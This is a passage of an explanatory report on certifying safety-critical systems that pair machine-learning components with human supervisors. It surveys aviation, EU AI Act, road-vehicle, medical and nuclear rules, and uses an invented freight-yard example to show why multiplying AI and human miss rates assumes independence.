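# Safety certification of systems that combine probabilistic AI with variable human behaviour

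## What safety certification demands, and why AI and human variability make it difficult

Safety certification is a formal decision by an authority or independent body, based on evidence the applicant submits, that a system meets its safety requirements. Airliners, railway signalling, medical devices and nuclear plants all need some form of certification before they enter service. A growing number of these systems combine a machine-learning component, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer, with a person who supervises it, acts on its advice or takes over from it. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has already marked suspicious areas, or a driver may watch a car steer itself.

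Certification must therefore cover the AI component, the people who use or supervise it, their interface and their procedures as a single system. Certification methods were developed for aircraft, cars and factory robots that ran under human control or supervision, with software that did only what its designers had specified. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that established safety processes still apply but need supplementing, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

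### The terms of a safety argument

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a lorry reversing towards someone the driver has not noticed. Risk combines how often the harm will happen with how bad it will be. A safety target is the most risk, or the highest frequency of some hazard, that the certifier will accept. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all protections are in place. Aviation's safety targets are largely numerical, while operators of British nuclear sites must show that they have reduced risks as low as is reasonably practicable, which involves weighing each further reduction against its cost.

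An integrity level is a grade of how rigorously a developer must specify, review and test a component. The worse the consequences if the component fails, the higher its level. In aviation these grades are called design assurance levels, and they run from A, for components whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification; validation checks that the specified system is safe and fit in real use. A system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a warning tone may sound within half a second of a fault, as the specification requires, but operators wearing ear protection may never hear it.

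The applicant gathers the results into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In stating the use, the applicant must specify the operational domain, the conditions under which the system has to work. For a joint system, these include conditions on the people, such as their training and shift length.

### How a target reaches a component

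Aviation has the most explicit scheme for passing a target down from a whole system to its parts. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how makers of large aircraft can comply with the agency's system safety rule. Under this guidance, each failure condition has a severity level, and each level has a maximum allowed probability.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest accepted average probability per flight hour |
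|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries, a less efficient crew | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

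The figure of one in a billion has a rougher origin than its precision suggests. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, while certifying Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which left a budget of one per ten million hours for all such catastrophes together. To check a design against that budget, analysts would have had to add up every hazard on the aircraft, and the authority found this impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

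10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982. It justifies keeping the figures unchanged by citing the safety record of aircraft in service since then. It also warns applicants not to rely on calculation alone, because a computed probability of one in a billion does not make a failure acceptable if experience shows that it can happen.

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no test programme can demonstrate the figure directly. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. According to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), developers begin with the functions of the aircraft, work out how each could fail and how severe the result would be, and assign the probability that matches that severity. They then pass the requirement down to systems and from there to individual software and hardware items.

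In a simplified case, an aircraft loses some function only if two independent channels both fail during a one-hour flight. If each channel fails about once in 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Duplication therefore replaces a failure rate too low for any laboratory to check with one that a laboratory can check. This works only if the channels fail independently. The FAA counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and, with narrow exceptions, it does not accept a design in which a single failure can lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

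Severity also passes down the chain, and it depends more on how the aircraft uses a component than on the component itself. Luettig and colleagues analysed a small neural network that identifies which device someone has connected to an aircraft computer from the device's electrical response, using coloured light-emitting diodes (LEDs) as the test case. If the network recognises nothing, the ordinary cabin lights stay off, which they classed as having no effect on safety because the emergency lighting gives enough light. They classed the same failure in the emergency lighting as hazardous. Confusing two LED colours is an inconvenience, but mistaking some other device for an LED and operating it as one could start a fire, which they classed as catastrophic. A certifier could learn almost nothing from a single accuracy figure that combined all these errors.

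### What the method assumes about software and people

Software faults are present from the start rather than developing through wear, and they cause a failure whenever a triggering input arrives. Engineers call such failures systematic. Exhaustive testing can find the faults in a simple system, but the FAA accepts that such testing may be impossible or impractical in a complex one and allows development assurance instead. Development assurance is a planned series of activities meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors in requirements, design and implementation. Its rigour increases with the severity of what could go wrong.

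The confidence comes from traceability. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of two helicopter makers and an avionics company, states that aviation's current standards assume developers specify a system's behaviour explicitly, can trace it and can verify it by deterministic testing. A reviewer can follow a requirement to the code that implements it and then to the test of that code, and can spot code that no requirement calls for.

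Machine learning breaks this chain at the start, because developers cannot fully specify the correct behaviour. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that anyone who could state the right output for every possible input could probably write conventional software and would not need AI. Developers instead write a broad requirement, such as finding the people in an image, and the training data become the working specification. Nobody can then point to the part of the network that implements a given requirement.

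Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, also fails for neural networks. It records how much of a program the tests have exercised, but every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, one test case can reach 100% coverage. Adelard warns that retraining a model to remove one error changes its behaviour on all inputs and will probably introduce other errors. Unlike conventional aviation software, a learned component enters a safety argument without a traceable design, although it does have a measured failure rate, which conventional software lacks.

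The method makes a simpler assumption about people. The FAA calls a crew member's mistake an error and does not count errors as failures, although they may cause failures or change their effects. Where safety depends on the crew's response to a failure, the applicant has to verify that the aircraft indicates the failure, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the required action in time. Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists judge this, using simulator or flight tests if the situation is complex. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, and the flight manual has to describe it. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If these requirements are met, with a recognisable indication and a workload that is not excessive, the analysis may treat the action as done,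 which in effect gives the pilot a zero probability of failing at that task.

That is less careless than it sounds, because airline pilots are selected, licensed and regularly examined, and a failing generator lights a warning for which they have rehearsed a procedure. An AI component that fails to detect a pedestrian triggers no warning to prompt such a procedure. The person has to notice the error from the scene itself and correct or stop it in time, a task known as human oversight. Adelard's plainest example is the safety driver of an autonomous car, who protects people only by recognising that the car is driving unsafely and intervening early enough to stop it.

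### What "probabilistic" means

Engineers use the single word "probabilistic" for at least three situations involving AI components, and each calls for different evidence.

Some components produce random output. A language model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probability, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Developers can often turn off this randomness or fix the sequence of random numbers. That makes the component repeatable, which helps people reproduce faults, but its answers may still be wrong.

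Developers usually freeze an obstacle detector after training it, so the same image always produces the same output. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that such outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", since they follow the statistical patterns in the training data. Adelard likewise describes the failures as systematic in principle, but treats them as random in practice because nobody can characterise in advance the inputs that will cause them. When a developer says that such a detector is right 99.9% of the time, the randomness comes from which inputs it receives.

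An AI component's failure rate depends on its surroundings as well as on the component itself. Suppose that a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. If one encounter in ten happens at night, the overall rate is about 1 in 920. If winter raises that share to three in ten, the rate becomes about 1 in 330, even though the software hasn't changed. Failures can also repeat. A detector that misses a grey trolley against a grey wall will miss it again on the next lap if the light and angle are the same, so a second look by the same component adds little.

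No known rate applies to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data on which developers trained and tested the component. Adelard describes the component's behaviour on such inputs as unspecified and unpredictable, because the data that serve as its specification do not cover them. In the LED example, the potential fire comes from a device other than an LED, and the designers added a separate network to flag unfamiliar electrical responses. Many models also attach a confidence value to each output. Adelard regards this value as an approximation at best, and advises against treating it as the probability that the output is right or using it in any reliability calculation.

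### How people vary

Adelard lists personality, cultural beliefs, age, experience of other AI systems, domain knowledge and technical competence among the factors that affect how far someone will trust an AI component, and adds that spotting a problem depends greatly on experience. An average hides this variation between people. If four supervisors each miss 1 warning sign in 400 and a fifth misses 1 in 25, their average is 1 in 100 when they share the work equally. If the system is certified at that average, the miss rate during the fifth supervisor's shift is four times the certified rate.

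The same person's performance also varies over time. Fatigue, boredom and workload alter it within a day, and practice or illness alters it over months. Observing a supervisor for an hour in the morning reveals little about how they will perform in the sixth hour of a quiet night. The FAA's severity classes partly account for this, because they count a failure as hazardous if it increases the crew's workload so much that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely.

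People also adapt to the system they are there to check. A 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, which Adelard quotes, describes two ways this happens. Some users distrust an AI system and second-guess whatever it does. Others come to assume it is right and stop monitoring it because it usually works well, so they are no longer an effective backup. The second pattern is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output, or relaxing attention, beyond what the AI's reliability warrants. It is also called automation bias or complacency.

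Certifiers need different evidence for each kind of human variability. They can measure differences between people by testing more of them, and changes within a person by testing at different hours and workloads. Adaptation is harder to capture before approval because it develops through long use of the real system, so a short trial with alert volunteers may miss it.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

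Some of the uncertainty in a joint system is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance. No amount of study can remove the uncertainty about which obstacle will turn up next, or whether the supervisor will be glancing at another screen when it does. Other uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the detector's true miss rate in a particular yard over a particular year is a definite number that nobody knows exactly, but study can narrow the range.

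A single error rate can hide this distinction. One miss in 1,000 independent trials and 100 misses in 100,000 both give a rate of 1 in 1,000. At 95% confidence, however, the shorter test rules out only true rates above about 4.7 in 1,000, while the longer one rules out rates above about 1.2 in 1,000. Both limits hold only if the trials resemble the encounters that the system will have in service. If the testers never included fog, or a person lying on the ground, more trials of the same sort won't show how the system performs in those cases. Similarly, if the testers studied people only in their first week with the system, the results won't show how those people behave later.

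Under the FAA's general approach, an applicant who cannot validate an assumption on which the acceptability of a failure depends should either add conservatism to the analysis or design, or show that the conclusion would hold despite the uncertainty. Both options require some margin between the estimate and the target.

### An invented example: the yard vehicle

This example and its numbers are invented. A freight yard runs a fleet of driverless vehicles. An AI component on each vehicle detects obstacles and triggers the brakes, and a remote supervisor watching the camera feed can also brake. In tests, the AI missed 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the supervisor, tested alone, missed 1 in 100. The safety target is at most 1 unhandled obstacle, meaning neither the AI nor the supervisor brakes, in 100,000 encounters. The fleet meets 100,000 obstacles a year.

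The obvious calculation multiplies the two rates:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The AI misses 100 of a year's 100,000 obstacles, and the supervisor catches 99 of those and misses one. The vehicle appears to meet its target with no margin.

A certifier would first question the AI's failure rate, because such rates are hard to bound. The figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to the obstacles in the test, and the yard may present different obstacles, or the same ones in different proportions. Adelard judges that testing can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs to AI components, and that these components cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, two obstacles a year get through.

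The supervisor's figure is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions. If the conditions change, so does the figure. The supervisor's 1 in 100 comes from searching for every obstacle without help, and it may not hold in service, where the same person watches a machine that brakes correctly 999 times out of 1,000. By using such a figure, the yard's owner has gone further than the FAA thinks feasible for flight crews. Other industries do estimate these probabilities, through human reliability analysis, but Adelard points out that the analysis relies on a detailed and accurate description of the system and clear criteria for success, and that AI components tend to lack both.

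Even if both rates are right, multiplying them is valid only if the AI and the supervisor fail independently. The yard needs to know the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the AI's misses that the supervisor also misses. It equals 1 in 100 only if the obstacles the AI misses are no harder for the supervisor to spot than any others, and if working alongside the AI has not made the supervisor less attentive. Low sun in the camera could cause both to miss the same obstacle. At a conditional miss rate of 5 in 100, five obstacles a year would get through, even if both original test results were correct. Nobody has yet tested the assumption of independence on which the yard's apparent compliance depends.

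## Which rules apply and what evidence they ask for

Before gathering evidence, an applicant has to agree with the certifier on which rules the system must meet. Aviation engineers call these rules the certification basis. Other sectors have no single name for them but need the same agreement.

The texts differ in force. A law binds everyone it covers. A regulator's guidance describes a way to satisfy the law that the regulator expects to accept, but an applicant may argue for another. Standards written by industry committees gain force only when a regulator recognises them or a contract requires them. A proposal binds nobody yet, although a manufacturer whose product will take five years to develop would be unwise to ignore one. Rules about AI components are multiplying, while rules about the people who work with them are mostly older. Few texts cover in any detail how the two perform together.

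### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI across the economy and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An AI component can be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or an aircraft. It can also be classed as high-risk if it is used in a sensitive area listed in an annex to the Act, such as critical infrastructure.

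Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the AI itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and its instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The Act doesn't set a figure for "appropriate", so a developer who declares 99% accuracy and one who declares 99.9% could both comply.

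The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much.

These duties concern what the design makes possible. As worded, a provider could largely satisfy them with a stop button, a clear display and a warning about over-reliance, without measuring how many of the AI's errors supervisors catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard it would be for courts and authorities to enforce a duty about awareness. In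 the invented freight yard, a supervisor who knows about automation bias may still be looking at another screen when the thousandth obstacle appears.

These articles may not apply directly to an applicant. Annex I of the Act sorts EU product laws into two lists. Medical devices are in Section A, where the high-risk duties apply in full, while aviation and road vehicles are in Section B. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that little of the Act applies to Section B products beyond the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and a group of closing articles that mostly amend other laws. One of these, Article 108, amends the EU's basic aviation law to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Articles 14 and 15 will therefore apply to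 an aircraft manufacturer only in whatever form the aviation rules give them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several parts of this scheme in July 2026:

- The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review names medical devices among the products that gain the extra time.
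- A type of system already lawfully on the market by its date stays outside the duties until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.
- Seven more articles of the aviation law now contain the instruction to take the high-risk requirements into account, and Article 108 itself has applied since 27 July 2026.
- An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or efficiency fall outside the definition, even inside a regulated product.

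The yard vehicle's obstacle detector has a safety function, while software that only shortened its routes would not. If the yard is in the EU and the vehicles never use public roads, they would probably count as machinery, which the Omnibus moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's own and apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a function that lets a supervisor receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. The regulation sets no figure for how often the supervisor must succeed.

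### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI applications by how the work is divided between the AI and its user. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
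| 1: Augmentation and assistance | Supports someone in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Decides and acts |
| 2: Cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically | Oversees the AI |
| 3: Advanced automation | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes little in real time, or not at all |

On this scale, the yard vehicle is at Level 2 because it brakes by itself under supervision. If the owner assigned so many vehicles to one supervisor that the supervisor could not realistically intervene in time, the system would in practice be at Level 3, regardless of how it was documented.

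EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they address Levels 1 and 2 and cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA intends to apply them first to the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act, and later to others.

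EASA expects evidence that the AI performs its function reliably within a declared operational domain, including how developers selected and labelled the data, how they tested robustness, and how they control versions. It also expects people to have a workable role, with training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover. EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Asking this brings authorities close to assessing the joint system. An applicant could answer that question with anything from a paragraph of expert judgement to a simulator study of fifty crews.

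EASA's paper links the evidence for AI to the existing aviation safety assessment and sets no new failure rate. EASA holds that AI must not lower safety expectations and that the assurance effort should match how much people rely on the system. For example, an AI tool used in an engineering office may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked.

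None of this is in force. AVweb reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual aviation domains. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, a guidance document that has developed faster than the rules. It extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the person is remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Comments on it closed on 12 August. A European applicant in October 2026 therefore still works from the existing airworthiness rules, plus any special conditions agreed with the agency for features those rules do not cover.

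The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out planned work but does not give applicants an accepted method. The FAA distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in operation. It favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, and it relies on industry standards for the detail. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, partly because the people who design and use it must remain responsible.

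The binding American rules make no exception for learned software. The probability limits for failure conditions still apply, as does the requirement to show that the crew will recognise a failure and act in time. Another rule for large aircraft, section 25.1302, requires manufacturers to give crews, as far as practicable, the means to manage errors reasonably expected in service, and EASA's specifications for large aircraft contain a matching provision. These rules cover the crew and their equipment together, but they contain nothing specific to learned components.

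Both agencies expect an industry standard to fill the gap on the AI side. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's main document, ARP6983/ED-324, covers how to develop and assure aeronautical systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with worked use cases to follow in mid-2027.

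The same page lists a separate draft report on human factors in safety-related AI systems, also due at the end of 2026. Although this split is convenient for specialists, an applicant could satisfy both the machine-learning standard and the human factors report and still have no evidence on whether the crew catches the errors this particular network makes.

### Road vehicles

Two international agreements govern vehicle rules. Under the United Nations' 1958 Agreement, which covers most of Europe, Japan and other countries, an authority approves a type of vehicle against UN Regulations, and other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval. The 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, produces global technical regulations that each country must turn into its own law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority approves the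 design beforehand.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads and the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over. Regulators first capped the system's speed at 60 km/h and later raised the cap to 130 km/h. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation's guidance on critical scenarios defines "preventable" by modelling a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, this reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The automated system should avoid any collision that the reference driver would have avoided.

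The regulation is just as specific about the real driver. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as eye movement or use of the controls, have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. To return control to the driver, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. The regulation does not specify what share of drivers must take over safely within those ten seconds, or how to count a driver who takes the wheel after nine seconds but then swerves.

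UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The main human hazard is over-reliance. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and bring the car to a controlled stop if the driver still does not respond. Manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse, avoid information that overstates what the system can do, and report on its operation in service. The regulation goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act by requiring the car itself to detect inattention. Again, there is no accepted rate at which drivers may miss the system's errors.

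On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted broader rules for automated driving systems in general. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The text for the 1958 Agreement is UN Regulation 185, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. There is a parallel global technical regulation for the 1998 Agreement.

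Under both texts, the main evidence is a safety case and an audited safety management system, which the organisation uses to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on these and on in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, likewise finds no single "bright-line performance metric" in the global regulation. Manufacturers can fit the evidence to a robotaxi or a motorway lorry, but an authority must judge each argument on its merits, and two authorities may reach different conclusions.

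Regulation 185 is unlikely to bind anyone before early 2027, because parties to the 1958 Agreement have six months to object to a new regulation. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which fits only the global technical regulation. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country must finish its own rulemaking before that regulation becomes enforceable, with wider implementation expected in 2027.

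Manufacturers base much of the underlying argument on industry standards. The older functional safety standard for vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a coding error. A detector that misses a grey trolley against a grey wall has not malfunctioned in that sense, because the miss results from its training, not from a fault. ISO 21448 (2022), on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways, such as trusting it too much. The developer looks for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduces the known ones, and argues that few unknown ones remain. The standard calls for acceptance criteria and validation targets but leaves the developer to choose and defend their values.

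ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI, including data sets, AI-specific errors and the argument that links them to vehicle safety. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less consensus. Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer asks for them.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices after the manufacturer shows that the new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The evidence therefore depends heavily on the product chosen for comparison. The agency encourages manufacturers to settle the study design in meetings before they submit.

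In January 2025 the FDA issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends what a marketing submission for such a device should contain. The recommendations cover the model and its development, the origin of the data, performance in relevant patient groups, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. A separate appendix covers usability, and a submission may also include a plan for later changes to the model.

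*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is the FDA's main guidance on evidence about users. Manufacturers identify critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Representative users then attempt these tasks in realistic conditions, and the manufacturer investigates the cause of every serious error. The FDA does not set an acceptable error rate. It treats the severity of harm as a better guide to what needs fixing, because the probability of a use error is difficult to determine and many such errors remain unforeseen until someone watches the device in use. The FAA is similarly reluctant to put a probability on crew error. The FDA's approach makes sense for a confusing infusion pump, whose maker can redesign the buttons. It is harder to apply when a doctor agrees with a plausible but wrong answer from an AI,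 because a small sample of users may never meet the cases in which the AI misleads them.

Medicine has gone further than other sectors in evaluating the AI and its user together. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. Under the seventh, developers of a model with a human in the loop should emphasise the performance of the "Human-AI team" rather than that of the model in isolation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a revised set in January 2025. The principles are only guidance and set no minimum performance for the team.

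FDA guidance first issued in 2012 describes a reader study for software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. Doctors interpret cases with and without the software, so the study measures how well doctor and software perform together. No comparable study is routine for aircraft or cars.

Numerical performance targets apply to individual products. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, had to correctly identify more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity). These targets were fixed before its trial began. It achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity (Abràmoff et al., 2018), and the FDA authorised it in 2018. The targets were specific to that device, disease and trial, so another developer could not simply reuse them.

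### Nuclear power

British nuclear regulation sets goals and leaves the method largely to the operator. The operator has to produce a safety case showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge it using ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. The principles give a basic safety level of 1 in 10,000 and an objective of 1 in a million for any off-site person's annual risk of death from accidents at the site. ONR expects a new facility to meet at least the basic safety level. Even when the risk is below the objective, the operator has to make any further reductions that are reasonably practicable.

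The principles also call for operators to analyse human actions that matter to safety, including how reliably people perform them. A nuclear safety case can therefore include a human error probability in the plant's overall risk estimate, which neither the FAA nor the FDA expects. A calculation like the yard's would fit most naturally in a nuclear safety case, but whoever prepares the case could make the same mistake of multiplying two failure rates as if they were independent.

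ONR has no AI-specific rule in this scheme. In September 2024 it published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* with the Canadian and American nuclear regulators. The paper encourages developers to weigh the consequences of an AI failure together with the AI's degree of autonomy. It sets no acceptance criteria and provides no test for the distrust and complacency it warns about.

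Adelard's report of March 2026 has even less official standing. ONR commissioned it to explore how regulation could safely enable AI, and it accompanies a route map for further research. Adelard describes the problem and recommends examining the whole system before the AI component, but following every recommendation would not by itself secure ONR's agreement. One of the report's working assumptions would still affect an application. Adelard considers only systems that finish training before deployment, because a system that keeps learning would require proof that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard judges infeasible in most cases.

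### Whether any rule sets an acceptable level of risk

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, claim that no major framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets it. They are referring to the AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, China's AI regulations and the Council of Europe's AI convention. They propose that an authority set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. A statistical test would then check whether the AI stays within that limit.

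Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify a measure for this. For many systems, the company selling the product will make that judgement. Regulation 185 and its global counterpart also leave the acceptable level of risk open to argument.

Some sectors do set numerical safety targets that also cover AI. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to a function whether it runs on relays or a neural network. Levy and Perl know this and use aviation as their model. ONR's targets likewise cover an entire nuclear site, including any AI on it. Even for road vehicles, a footnote in EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.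 Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

These numbers apply at the level of an aircraft function, a vehicle or a site. The sectors lack an accepted way to assign a share of the number to a learned component and then show that the component meets it. Levy and Perl's second complaint, about verification, is therefore stronger than their first. A public threshold would also have an advantage over the safety-case approach, because applicants could not each choose a lenient target, and anyone could repeat the test and overturn the certificate. But Levy and Perl's certificate would cover only the model. A detector could pass comfortably in the yard even if its supervisor missed half of the obstacles that the detector missed.

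None of the rules and guidance covered here sets a general limit on how often the AI and the person may fail together. For driving, Regulation 157 comes closest, but it specifies times in seconds and signs that the driver is available, not a failure rate. Nuclear practice allows the joint failure rate to be calculated but does not prescribe the result for any particular pair. The yard's target of 1 unhandled obstacle in 100,000 encounters does not come from any regulation, so the yard's owner would have to propose it and persuade the certifier to accept it, preferably before paying for tests. They would also need to agree whether the target is per encounter or per hour, whether late braking counts as a failure, and whether the target applies to the average supervisor or the weakest one on the rota.

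The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Text | About the AI | About the people | About both together | Number set? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airworthiness rules with FAA guidance | Nothing specific to learned software | Crew recognise failures and act in time | Equipment helps crew manage errors | Yes, by severity of failure | Law and guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Data, robustness, performance in a declared domain | Training, alerts, override | Workable human oversight | No separate AI figure; relies on the aviation safety assessment | Proposal |
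| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development and assurance of machine learning | Separate draft report | No final text | No final text | Draft standard |
| UN Regulation 157 | Avoids collisions a careful driver would prevent | Availability checks | Timed handover | Times and a reference driver, no failure rate | Law where countries apply it |
| UN Regulation 171 | Controlled assistance within stated limits | Monitoring of engagement | Warnings and a controlled stop | No failure rate | Law where countries apply it |
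| UN Regulation 185 and global technical regulation | Safety case, audit, in-service monitoring | Depends on the user's role | Part of the safety case | No | Adopted June 2026; national steps remain |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Insufficient performance, data, AI errors | Foreseeable misuse | Hazardous scenarios | Developer chooses | Voluntary standard and specification |
| FDA guidance on AI devices and human factors | Data, performance by patient group | Critical tasks in realistic use | Reader studies for some imaging software | Product by product | Guidance; AI text issued as a draft in 2025 |
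| Good machine learning practice | Sound data and testing | Human factors, interpretable output | Performance of the human-AI team | No | Guiding principles |
| ONR's principles | Nothing specific to AI | Analysis of human reliability | Both can enter the site's risk estimate | Yes, for the site | Regulator's guidance |
| Three-regulator paper and Adelard report | Consequence of failure, autonomy | Trust and complacency | Whole-system view | No | Considerations; commissioned research |
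| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared to users | Ability to understand, override and stop | Awareness of over-reliance | No | Law; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |

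## Defining the human's role and finding the hazards of interaction

The yard's owner cannot measure how well the supervisor performs until someone writes down what the supervisor is supposed to do. "A remote supervisor monitors the vehicles" is too vague, because it could describe either a person who stops the vehicle at every obstacle or one who glances at the screens between phone calls. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an organisation has to assign oversight explicitly, and that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise the need and have enough control to act on it. An organisation that makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so has only the illusion of human control.

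### What the applicant credits the person with

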